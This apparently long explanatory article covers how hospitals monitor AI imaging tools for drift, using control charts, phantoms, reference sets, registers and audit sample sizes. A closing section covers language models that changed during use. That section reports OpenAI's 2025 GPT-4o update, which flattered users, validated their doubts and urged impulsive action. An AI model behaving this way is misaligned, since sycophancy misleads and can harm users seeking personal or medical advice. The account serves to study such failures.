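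According to Westgard, a laboratory that rejected every run outside 2 standard deviations would reject 9% of good runs with two control measurements per run and almost 18% with four. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook chapter on statistical process control, calculates that a limit of 3 standard deviations gives one false alarm in about 370 tests. However, the wider limit misses more real changes. Each extra rule catches more changes but also adds false alarms.

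The same problem arises when a hospital tracks several metrics. If the Royal Marsden's 11 paired metrics were independent, at least one would break Rule 1 in 40% of tests even when nothing was wrong. The true figure is lower because the metrics overlap heavily (the peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, is calculated from another metric on the list). Even so, a hospital would do well to choose one or two metrics in advance.

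The limits are estimates. With 50 patients, the baseline standard deviation could easily be 10% too small or too large, so the real false-alarm rate for Rule 1 could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

### What the metrics caught

The eight constancy tests showed no clear change from the baseline. One patient's result on one paired metric fell outside 2 standard deviations, and the researchers put this down to the patient moving. Even without movement, there is a 31% chance that at least one of eight normal results will fall outside that limit.

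The scanners had no significant updates during the study, so the researchers had no known change to detect and made their own. They used the raw signals from five patients on each scanner to reconstruct the images again in three ways: with stronger noise removal, with weaker noise removal, and with an added filter that enhances edges and smooths the image. Two radiologists then scored the altered images from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent).

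The table compares their scores with the results for three metrics. The spectral angle compares the pattern of brightness in the two images, and visual information fidelity estimates how much information from the standard image is retained in the AI image. BRISQUE, an unpaired metric, scores how natural an image looks. "Alarm" means at least one of Rules 2 to 4 applied.

| Change | Spectral angle: patients outside 2 standard deviations | Visual information fidelity | BRISQUE | Average overall quality, first radiologist (3.70 before) | Average overall quality, second radiologist (3.46 before) |
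|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger noise removal | 20 of 20 | No alarm | No alarm | 3.75 | 3.55 |
| Weaker noise removal | 20 of 20 | Alarm | No alarm | 3.10 | 2.55 |
| Added filter | 12 of 20 | Alarm | Alarm (Rule 4 only) | 2.40 | 2.35 |

The other two unpaired metrics triggered no alarm for any of the changes, including the filter that lowered the images' scores by more than a point out of four. Differences between patients' bodies probably hide a change in a metric taken from one image. Comparing that image with a second scan of the same patient removes most of these differences.

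The spectral angle reacted least to the change that radiologists disliked most. It also reacted strongly to increased noise removal, which left overall quality about the same. An alarm therefore means the images are different, and a radiologist still has to decide whether they are worse. In this case, both radiologists saw less noise, but one found the layers of the rectal wall harder to tell apart and the other found the wall less sharp.

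The radiologists' scores also have a weakness. The "before" scores came from an earlier session and covered all 50 baseline patients, so a small difference could reflect which patients were scored. The drop after the added filter is too large to be explained this way.

A paired metric also depends on the standard scan, which is the reference here, like the technician's flow meter, and needs the same care. If an update changed the standard reconstruction but not the AI, the chart would wrongly indicate a problem with the AI. If a worn part degraded both scans equally, the chart might show very little change.

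### One extra scan a month

Each month, the Royal Marsden adds a standard scan for only the first suitable patient on each scanner. The extra scan takes about six minutes, so with four scanners the checks take less than five hours a year. The AI saves about 20 minutes on every examination.

Testing one patient a month takes little work but can be slow to detect a change. If an update moved the average result by 2 standard deviations, Rule 2 or Rule 3 would catch it within three months only a little over half the time. Larger changes would show sooner. The altered noise settings put every patient outside the spectral angle's warning limit, so a single test would have triggered a warning. Testing the first patient after every update, in addition to the monthly test, would remove much of the delay.

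White and colleagues numbered their patients in one sequence across all four scanners. On such a chart, a fault in one scanner would appear as one bad result among three good ones, and Rules 3 and 4, which depend on runs of results, would rarely apply. Each scanner needs its own chart, but collecting four results in a row would then take four months.

The paired metrics did not differ significantly between scanners, which the researchers take as a sign that the method works across machines. But only six patients were scanned on one of the machines, too few to rule out a modest difference. The study also covered only one hospital, one manufacturer and one part of the body.

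Some alarms will come from mistakes in setting up the test. *Long-term performance evaluation of a 1.5T MR-Linac using statistical process control techniques* describes control charts for a machine that combines MRI with radiotherapy. The two major image-quality alarms were caused by a receiver coil that had not been fully lowered and another test object left on the couch. If a hospital had switched off its AI at each of these alarms, both shutdowns would have been unnecessary.

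### Ten months of passed tests

Control charts set limits based on how much results normally vary, but many equipment tests use fixed tolerances. The *ACPSEM position paper* (Ireland, Perdomo and colleagues, 2024) recommends a monthly constancy test for X-ray machines in Australia and New Zealand. Staff make one exposure with the same set-up each time and compare it with the baseline. The total radiation output, measured as dose multiplied by area, may differ by up to 15%, and the average pixel value and its variation by up to 20% each.

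Neither approach is complete. On a very steady machine, a 2% change might fall outside a control chart's limits without affecting any diagnosis, while a 20% tolerance could let a real fault through. White and colleagues' limits show which results are unusual. The team acknowledges that someone still has to find out how large a change matters to a radiologist.

A badly chosen fixed limit can hide a fault for a long time. In *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, Carver, Willis and colleagues (2018) describe a chest X-ray machine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Engineers replaced its detector in August 2014. The images soon developed prominent grid lines and false white edges, but radiologists kept reading them for ten months before one complained.

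The machine had passed its test every week, even while faulty. One measurement, the contrast between two areas divided by the noise, had fallen to 6.85, still well above the manufacturer's minimum of 3. After engineers recalibrated the detector, it rose to 12.91. A tolerance of 20% from the baseline would have caught the fall within weeks.

Carver and colleagues call such tests "snapshots", because the rules rarely require anyone to compare a result with earlier ones. The hospital was already testing weekly, but it did not compare the results with the baseline. Physicists had also made a more sensitive measurement of the detector every year since 2009 without checking the results against any limits. When they did check, they found that the calibration had been wrong for years, probably since a computer failure in 2007 after which somebody loaded an old backup file.

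The researchers also measured noise in the lungs on patients' own X-rays. A control chart of this metric would have raised an alarm on 20 August 2014, about two weeks after the repair. However, they set the chart's limits afterwards, partly from images taken once the fault was fixed, so a chart running at the time might have raised the alarm later. Lung noise is an unpaired metric, and software can calculate it for every patient without extra scanning time. Three unpaired metrics failed at the Royal Marsden, but others could still be useful, and one designed for the rectal wall might do better.

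### Why a phantom may mislead an AI

Hospitals already test most imaging equipment with phantoms, the artificial objects that the Aberdeen researchers proposed for testing AI. The Dutch guidelines described in *DSC Perfusion MRI Artefact Reduction Strategies* recommend scanning a phantom every two weeks after a hospital installs an MRI scanner, then about once a month, and again after maintenance.

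Phantoms work well for testing ordinary reconstruction, which applies the same mathematics to any object. When an AI works from fewer measurements, many different images would fit the signals it receives, so it fills the gaps with patterns learned from training images of people. A plastic cylinder with rows of holes has no muscle, fat or bowel wall, so the AI may reconstruct it badly and still work well on patients. It may also reconstruct the cylinder's simple shapes perfectly but blur a small tumour.

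In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction Using Digital Image Quality Phantoms*, Tan, Delfino and Zeng (2024) tested this kind of transfer at the FDA. They trained versions of a reconstruction network called AUTOMAP only on brain scans, then gave them simulated signals from discs. In one test, faint discs sat along ten spokes, and software counted the spokes on which it could detect every disc. The table shows average results for the less noisy of two sets of test images.

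| Reconstruction | Signal-to-noise ratio | Spokes detected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mathematics | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| AI trained on low-field scans, full data | 27.1 | 7.1 |
| AI trained on low-field scans, half the data | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| AI trained on high-field scans, full data | 45.7 | 1.4 |
| AI trained on high-field scans, half the data | 48.1 | 0.8 |

One network handled discs almost as well as the standard method although it had not been trained on any, so training on people does not always make an AI fail on a phantom. But the signal-to-noise ratio rose as the faint discs disappeared, probably because the networks had learned to smooth the image. A constancy test that used only this ratio would have ranked the worst network first. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the networks also lose faint lesions in real brains, so some of the loss may be specific to discs.

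Paired metrics can mislead in a similar way. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, diagnostic performance fell even though AI reconstruction scored higher on structural similarity, a common paired metric, than a simple reconstruction of the same fast scans (0.78 versus 0.68).

The obvious remedy is a more lifelike phantom. In *Validation of Synthetic Megavoltage Computed Tomography (MVCT) for Dose Calculation*, Corso, Martinel and colleagues (2026) warn that AI trained mostly on patients may fail on phantoms not shaped like a body. The developers of a bone-density phantom had this problem with vertebrae made of plain cylinders and blocks, so they built a realistic vertebra to test AI (*Development of L1 Vertebral Anthropomorphic Model for Densitometric Phantom Improvement*).

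Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection*, used a realistic model head with three aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They scanned it more often than would be ethical with a patient, making 126 sets of CT images (detailed X-ray images of slices through the body) at 21 radiation doses and with two reconstruction methods. They then ran every set through a commercial AI tool.

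The tool found one 4-millimetre aneurysm in 93% of the image sets, another of the same size in 75%, and a 2-millimetre one in 2%. With the hospital's usual reconstruction method, it found both larger aneurysms every time at doses of 8 milligrays or more. With an older method, it sometimes missed one of them at 15 and 19 milligrays, although a higher dose normally gives a clearer image. Five neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at every dose above 2 milligrays.

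The comparison favours the radiologists, because they knew which aneurysms to look for and the FDA had cleared the tool only for aneurysms larger than 5 millimetres. A test on one plastic head is also weak evidence of how often the tool misses aneurysms in the population. This matters less for a constancy test, because the hospital only needs to know whether the tool still finds what it found before.

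### How a reference set goes out of date

Unlike the phantom, a reference set of real patients includes anatomy. White and colleagues showed how to use one when they altered the reconstruction. They needed only the stored raw signals, so they did not have to call patients back. A hospital could save the signals from 20 patients, run them through each new version of the AI, and compare the images with the old ones. Because the signals would be identical, any difference would come from the software. Corso and colleagues cite guidelines from European and American professional bodies that strongly recommend a new quality check after an update, before the AI returns to use.

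Tests on stored signals cannot detect a fault that develops in the scanner later, just as tests on old mammograms could not have detected the Aberdeen fault. A phantom can help detect such a fault, and a fresh pair of scans tests the scanner and the AI together. Some products also cannot be tested with stored data. Goelz and colleagues could not run old patient data through their hospital's aneurysm tool.

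A reference set also goes out of date. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a new detector, a new anti-scatter grid or a different dose can change how mammograms look. A set of older images then tests the AI on a kind of image the hospital no longer produces, so the AI can keep its perfect score on the set while performing worse on current patients.

Raw images would stay useful for longer, but hospitals rarely keep them. Mackenzie and colleagues argue for training AI on raw images because their appearance changes less. Reprocessing them could also keep a reference set current. If Aberdeen had stored raw mammograms and the manufacturer had let staff reprocess them with the new software, a test on those images would probably have shown the jump in Mia's scores before the first woman was screened on an upgraded machine.

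The patients in the set can become unrepresentative as well. At the Royal Marsden, 64% were having follow-up scans under active surveillance. If the hospital began using the AI mainly for newly diagnosed cancers, its baseline would come from the wrong group of patients. For tools that make a diagnosis, the known answers can also become outdated. After Epic changed its definition of sepsis in 2022, some correct predictions would have counted as errors against any reference set labelled under the old definition.

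The monthly scans can be used to refresh the set, since four scanners supply 48 new pairs a year. But a baseline that always consists of the latest year's results can hide slow drift. Suppose performance slips by 0.1 standard deviations a month. The average new result would stay only about 0.65 standard deviations below the mean of the previous 12 months, however long the decline lasted, but it would cross the 2-standard-deviation limit against the original baseline after 20 months. A hospital that adds new patients should therefore keep the old baseline too, and run both sets through the same version of the AI before relying on the new set.

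## Registers, acceptance tests and audits for AI in radiology

The Royal Marsden team designed its checks for a single AI tool, but a radiology department may run a dozen tools from different companies. Professional bodies in Britain and the United States have begun to write general procedures that cover all of them and borrow heavily from equipment maintenance. It is unclear whether the checks a single hospital can afford would reveal that a tool had begun to miss disease.

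### Mammography law as a pattern

Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that hospitals should install and check AI tools much as they do scanners. They suggest the US Mammography Quality Standards Act as a model. Under the Act, a breast-imaging facility must test its equipment at installation and regularly afterwards, maintain it, train its staff and audit its results. Every year it compares its radiologists' mammogram readings with biopsy results.

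The mammography audit goes further than ordinary equipment maintenance. A technician who tests an infusion pump measures the flow of fluid but doesn't check what happened to the patients. The mammography audit compares diagnoses with confirmed outcomes, so it tests the machine, the image and the reader together. Mahmood and colleagues want hospitals to check AI diagnoses in the same way.

Their programme has four steps:

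1. Staff give a newly installed tool an acceptance test, which is usually stricter than later routine checks.
2. They record its performance as the baseline.
3. They monitor the tool so that they notice changes early.
4. They test it again after any change to the workflow that could affect its output.

Tools for triage or diagnosis would also have a full assessment every year, so the proposal combines scheduled with event-triggered re-evaluation.

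The acceptance test uses two sets of cases. The manufacturer supplies one, with the expected results and tolerances, and the hospital assembles the other from its own patients. Having both helps locate a fault. A tool that fails the manufacturer's cases probably has an installation problem, such as images arriving in the wrong format. If it passes those but fails the hospital's, the local patients or scanners probably differ from those the developer used, as they did for Mia in Aberdeen. A hospital without a local set can run the tool on incoming patients for a trial period, without using the results in their care.

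Mahmood and colleagues give the example of software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. Staff compare its outlines with those drawn by experts, and may reject the tool if it falls outside the agreed limits. Once it is in use, clinicians correct small errors by hand. If they have to redraw an organ from scratch, the hospital investigates with the vendor.

The paper is a commentary and presents no trial showing that such a programme prevents harm. It introduces the work of a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, whose members test imaging equipment for a living. Mammography is also an easier case than most, because the law covers one type of examination and a biopsy can show whether many suspicious findings are cancer. Mahmood and colleagues accept that each AI tool will need its own programme.

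### What a register of AI tools records

Since 1 October 2024, British law has required every provider to keep a register of the software that helps its staff interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The Royal College of Radiologists makes this register the first of four steps in its guidance of March 2026. Departments then decide what to monitor, set up data collection, and act on any problems. The College also suggests listing other AI devices, such as tools for MRI and ultrasound.

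In the United States, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a "practice parameter" for imaging AI in May 2026. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), which helped write it, calls it an "operating manual" (SIIM, 2026). According to ACR's summary (ACR, 2026), practices should keep a register of all their AI tools, including versions and intended uses. A draft on ACR's website lists more items for the register, though the adopted wording may differ. The table compares the draft's list with the five facts British law requires and with CMS's guidance on ordinary hospital equipment.

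| What the register records | CMS guidance on equipment | UK law on imaging software | Draft ACR–SIIM parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Name | Name | Support contact |
| Product | Model and serial number | Brand name | Each deployed model |
| Software version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Acceptance | Year of first installation and year of current version | Deployment |
| Who is responsible | Owning department | No | Clinician who champions the tool |
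| Intended use and excluded patients | No | No | Yes |
| Test results | In separate records | No | Acceptance tests and later monitoring |

The British register would help a hospital find out whether it runs a version known to be faulty. It would be much less useful for investigating drift, because it has no test history and gives dates only by year. The Aberdeen researchers could identify the X-ray upgrade as the cause because they knew when each machine had received it. A hospital could comply fully with the British rule and still be unable to tell whether a tool's results changed before or after a new version arrived. Recording the day of installation would solve this with almost no effort.

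The College gives a hypothetical case that shows why intended use belongs in the register. A hospital uses AI to move abnormal brain scans to the front of the queue. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours because the tool is only for adults. The radiographer has noticed the bleed but assumes the tool will flag it. The tool's performance has not drifted, and testing its accuracy on adults would reveal no fault. A list of excluded patients might have prevented the delay if the staff on duty had known about it. In the example, the department keeps the tool and moves every child's brain scan to the top of the list.

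### Acceptance tests and stop rules

The ACR parameter also tells practices to run local acceptance tests before deployment. In the draft, local experts evaluate the tool on local data, using measures and acceptable results they agreed on beforehand. Agreeing on these first matters because a hospital that has already paid for a tool and connected it to its systems will be tempted to accept whatever score the tool gets. The draft also excludes the clinician who requested the tool from the group that approves it, and does not expect the manufacturer to take part.

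The draft allows testing in a "sandbox", a computer system separate from the one used for patients. It also allows testing after the tool has been deployed to a small number of users, which is closer to a pilot than an acceptance test because the tool can already influence patients' care.

The draft does not cover AI that works only inside a scanner, such as software that speeds up MRI. It would therefore exclude the Royal Marsden's image-building tool, and a hospital would have to include such tools in its ordinary scanner tests.

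After deployment, the ACR wants practices to watch for drift and safety problems and to define "stop rules", which set in advance the results that will lead a hospital to switch a tool off. The Royal College suggests that a drop in sensitivity, or more disagreement between the AI and radiologists, could lead to extra sampling or a temporary suspension, but it leaves the thresholds to each hospital. Switching off an AI tool can be harder than removing a faulty pump from a ward, because the tool may run on a server that the radiology department does not control. A useful stop rule would therefore also name someone with the authority and access to switch the tool off.

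### The pneumothorax audit

The College compares monitoring to the MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for most British cars over three years old. The comparison is loose, because an authorised tester checks a car against national limits, while a hospital checks its AI tool against limits it sets itself, as often as it thinks the risk requires.

The College's detailed example is a tool that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The audit begins in "shadow mode", in which the AI reads the X-rays but clinicians do not see its results. Staff compare the results with the radiologists' reports, and experts review the disagreements. Staff repeat the audit once the tool is in use and check whether emergency doctors now recognise more cases before the radiologist's report arrives.

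In a simple version, staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This shows how many flags were right, but it cannot find a pneumothorax the AI missed. In a fuller version, software searches all the reports for the word "pneumothorax", leaves out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches the rest with the AI's results. Staff can then calculate the enhanced detection rate:

enhanced detection rate = extra cases found by the AI / all confirmed cases

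Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and the radiologists report 90 of them. The AI flags 81 of those 90, and 4 of the 10 that the radiologists missed. Experts confirm the extra 4, which makes 94 confirmed cases, so the enhanced detection rate is 4/94, or 4.3%. The AI's sensitivity appears to be 85/94, or 90%, but its true sensitivity is 85/100, or 85%. The apparent figure is too high because nobody reviews the six patients whom both the AI and the radiologists missed.

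The College argues that full expert review may be unnecessary if the aim is only to detect change and staff use the same method each time. That is reasonable when a hospital compares two shadow audits. Comparing a shadow audit with one from live use is riskier, because in live use radiologists can see the AI's answer and may be swayed by it. Their agreement with the AI could then rise even though the AI had not improved.

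### How many scans an audit needs

The number of cases needed to detect a change from a known baseline is roughly

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the new value. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

To detect a fall in a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, an audit needs 316 scans, all from patients who have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only on those patients. If 2% of scans come from such patients, the hospital has to collect about 15,800 scans. At 100 scans a day, that takes more than five months, and the audit would still miss the decline one time in five. Detecting a fall to 80% takes 86 scans from patients with the disease, or 4,300 scans in total.

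Even these figures hold only if the hospital knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs nearly 700 positive cases, which means about 34,000 scans.

The mammography pattern has the same sample-size problem. Aberdeen's screening service would need just over two years to collect 316 cancers. A yearly audit at a service of that size could confirm that an AI tool was not failing badly, but would probably miss a five-point loss of sensitivity.

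The Royal College's own example requires far fewer scans. The College suggests a targeted review if disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. Detecting that rise takes 127 X-rays if the 3% is a firm baseline, or about 325 in each audit if it is not. These figures assume that staff measure disagreement across all the X-rays. But the College refers to the rate "for pneumothorax cases", and if it means only patients with the condition, the hospital would again have to wait until it had enough such patients.

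Disagreement across all X-rays is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to missed disease. If 2% of scans are positive, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% adds only one disagreement per 1,000 scans, raising the rate from 3.0% to 3.1%. Detecting that rise would take about 230,000 scans. Even if the AI stopped finding any pneumothorax, disagreement would rise by only 1.8 percentage points, so a jump from 3% to 8% must come mostly from false alarms or a change in the reports. An audit of total disagreement would quickly catch a fault like Aberdeen's, where recalls tripled, but it could easily miss a tool that flagged too few patients, as happened with the Philips machines in St Gallen.

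A hospital can avoid part of the problem by choosing positive cases from its archive, as Mahmood and colleagues propose for local test sets. It then needs 316 positive cases but not the other 15,500 scans. If the tool has fixed weights, rerunning a handful of stored cases is enough to show that someone has changed the software, because the scores should otherwise stay the same. Finding out whether the new version is worse takes many more cases.

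### Pooling results in Assess-AI

Hospitals can also combine their data. In November 2024, ACR launched Assess-AI, a national registry of results from AI tools in use. Hospitals remove patients' identities, then submit the AI's results, details of the scan, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this answer with the AI tool's result. Each hospital can see how often the two agree, and how its figures compare with those of similar hospitals and the whole country.

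If 20 hospitals each used the same version of a tool on 100 scans a day, together they would collect 316 positive cases in about eight days. Pooling results works well for detecting a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad update. A fault caused by one hospital's scanner would barely change the combined figures, so that hospital would have to find it in its own results, which accumulate as slowly as before.

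ACR calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models can invent findings or be overconfident. When a disease is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the AI tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a brain bleed and the AI tool flags 180 of them. If the language model misreads 1% of the 9,800 negative reports as positive, the registry will count 298 bleeds instead of 200, and the tool's sensitivity will appear to be about 60% instead of 90%. Staff could discover the error by examining cases where the AI tool and the language model disagree, which the registry's software lets them do at their own hospital.

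A steady error rate in the language model would leave the trend in agreement roughly intact. But if ACR switched to another language model or reworded its prompt, agreement could shift at every hospital even if the imaging tools hadn't changed. ACR says it tests the prompts and monitors the language models' performance, which is equivalent to calibrating a technician's flow meter.

Enrolment gives a rough idea of how far these practices have spread. Assess-AI had 26 participating health systems with 171 facilities in June 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme that ACR started in 2024, has attracted larger organisations, with 22 health systems and 965 facilities, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, explains that organisations join ARCH-AI by attesting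 that they have a register, acceptance tests and monitoring. Attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection or test results. The figures also do not show how many hospitals outside the two schemes test their AI.

ACR announced a more demanding accreditation programme on 1 December 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will begin with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess areas including acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. Unlike the certificate that mammography facilities need to operate legally in the United States, AI accreditation is not required by law, so hospitals with the weakest checks can choose not to take part.

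### Duties of the hospital and the manufacturer

British law requires a manufacturer to monitor its device's performance throughout the device's life. The hospital is responsible for monitoring it locally. The Royal College gives departments a list of questions for suppliers, including how they look for drift, whether they retest after updates or when new scanners appear, and whether they collect incident reports from all their customers. It also tells hospitals to report adverse incidents to the regulator themselves, whether or not the vendor is involved.

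Mahmood and colleagues propose that manufacturers supply a reference set, the expected performance, and tolerances for installation and upgrades. They also want companies to disclose whose images they used in development, so that a hospital can compare those people with its own patients. The ACR draft adds that manufacturers should warn customers before introducing a new version. These measures would make a hospital's own tests cheaper and better timed. But an AI company may not know that another company has upgraded the hospital's X-ray machines. Only the hospital is well placed to link its registers of AI tools and scanners.

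A third company may supply the platform that sends images to the AI and returns the results. The College advises hospitals to decide in advance who will produce the monitoring data, because each supplier might otherwise leave the job to the other.

Some manufacturers now offer monitoring as a product. In November 2026, Lunit introduced software that shows breast-imaging sites how the company's AI is performing and how their screening results change over time (Imaging Technology News, *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs*, 2026). This could help a hospital without data scientists notice changes, but the hospital should use its own cases to decide whether to keep the tool.

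### Cost and duplicated work

Monitoring fees are modest. Assess-AI charges between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the numbers of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for an organisation new to ACR's registries. Staff time is likely to cost more. An audit of 325 X-rays with 8% disagreement leaves an expert 26 cases to review, which takes an afternoon. Auditing a single tool on 15,800 scans with even 3% disagreement leaves 474 cases, which would take a radiologist about 40 hours at five minutes each.

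The Royal College recognises that not every NHS hospital can search its reports automatically, and that monitoring should not use up the time that AI saves. It therefore proposes auditing tools for urgent conditions such as pneumothorax more often and low-risk tools more lightly. American hospitals follow the same principle when they single out critical equipment. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, but each audit still needs just as many positive cases.

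Christoph Wald, who chaired ACR's informatics commission, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* that even products cleared by the FDA need local tests. This is a reply to another objection, that hospitals would repeat tests the manufacturer has already done. Utano and Hudnall report for ACR's press that Keith Dreyer of ACR's Data Science Institute says radiologists have to check these tools' accuracy because the FDA has not developed surveillance of them after release. Both men speak for an organisation that sells monitoring services, but independent evidence supports them. Mahmood and colleagues cite a study by Voter and others in which a commercial detector of brain bleeds was less accurate on one hospital's cases, and the researchers could not explain some of its errors. Mia's first threshold in Aberdeen is another example.

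Hospitals can still avoid some duplication. ACR's online catalogue of AI products now includes a calculator that predicts how a tool will behave at a given frequency of disease. For a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, 27% of flags will be correct if 2% of patients have the disease, and 67% if 10% have it. A hospital can learn this without testing anything, but an acceptance test has to check that the published sensitivity and specificity hold for its own patients and scanners, as the calculation assumes.

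Hospitals with the same scanner model, the same software version and similar patients could probably share one large acceptance test. Each would then need only a short check that its own installation gave the same results. To share a test this way, hospitals would need registers that list exact version numbers for both the AI and the scanner.

### The laboratory alternative

Hospitals could also treat an AI tool as a laboratory test instead of a piece of equipment. A laboratory that follows ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, verifies a new test before using it on patients and regularly runs control samples to check that results stay within limits. It also takes part in external quality assessment, in which an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results.

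The comparison suits AI well because a blood test and an AI tool both turn something taken from a patient into a result that a doctor may act on. External assessment would also address two problems with local audits. An organiser could assemble several hundred positive cases with confirmed diagnoses and send them to every hospital, including small ones that would need years to collect as many. The organiser would keep the answers, so neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would mark its own results. The organiser would have to replace the cases regularly, or developers might train their tools on them.

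Circulated images can't reveal a change in a department's own scanner, because they come from somebody else's, whereas a circulated blood sample goes through the laboratory's own analyser. Mia would therefore have passed such a test after the Aberdeen upgrade. Many laboratories also track the average of their patients' results, because a sudden shift suggests that an analyser has changed. A radiology department can partly solve the problem in the same way, by tracking the share of scans that its AI flags each week, which the Royal College already suggests doing between full audits.

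## Language models that changed while people were using them

A radiology department can usually find out which version of an AI tool it runs, but people who use a chatbot often cannot. The best-known large language models run on the supplier's computers. Users see a product name and the answers, and the supplier can change the model at any time without changing the name.

Four kinds of change can make a language model's answers worse. The supplier can install new weights. It can change the model's instructions, including the system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's first message. The serving software, which assigns requests to machines and turns the model's calculations into text, can develop a fault. People can start using the model for something new. The last three can happen without any change to the weights.

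### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began installing new weights for GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem. Staff changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

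The update had generally done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the experts' doubts against the good results and released the update.

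OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training, so users' approval helped to train the model as well as to evaluate it. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The way people used ChatGPT had changed too. OpenAI writes that many people had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. Flattery could do far more harm to someone thinking of stopping their medication than to someone asking about a spreadsheet. A change in use like this can make a set of tests inadequate even if the model never changes.

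### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Some answers from Anthropic's model Claude got worse in August and September 2025. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software used to run the model.

| Fault | Models affected | Main dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the last fixes on 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
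| Stray characters and errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September (28 August for the Opus models) | Not published |
| Wrong choices of the next token | Haiku 3.5, probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) | Not published |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its machines made the problem much worse, and it peaked two days later. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Anthropic reports that about 30% of those who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Few requests made through other companies' cloud services were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004%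 on Google's.

The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a repair. In December 2024 engineers had installed a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, thought they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. Similarly, overhauling a machine that was running well can introduce new failures. The notices Anthropic posted at the time, *Model output quality* (2025), give start and end dates for the third fault that are each one day later.

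Anthropic's routine evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still be right.
- The evaluations were noisy.
- The third fault came and went. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.
- Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.
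- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

A calculation with invented error rates shows how hard the misrouting was to detect when it affected few requests. Suppose the right servers get 10% of test questions wrong and the wrong servers get 30% wrong. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula for the pneumothorax audit, detecting that rise takes about 277,000 questions. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 13.2%, and about 740 questions are enough. Each question would also have to be sent in a separate conversation, because a single long conversation would probably stay on the same kind of server.

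### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and many found the program less intelligent. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

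On 26 March Anthropic released code that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude went on editing programs without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

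On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. One evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of this affected Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to the model. Anyone who tested Claude through the API that spring would have found it working normally while Claude Code users were having problems.

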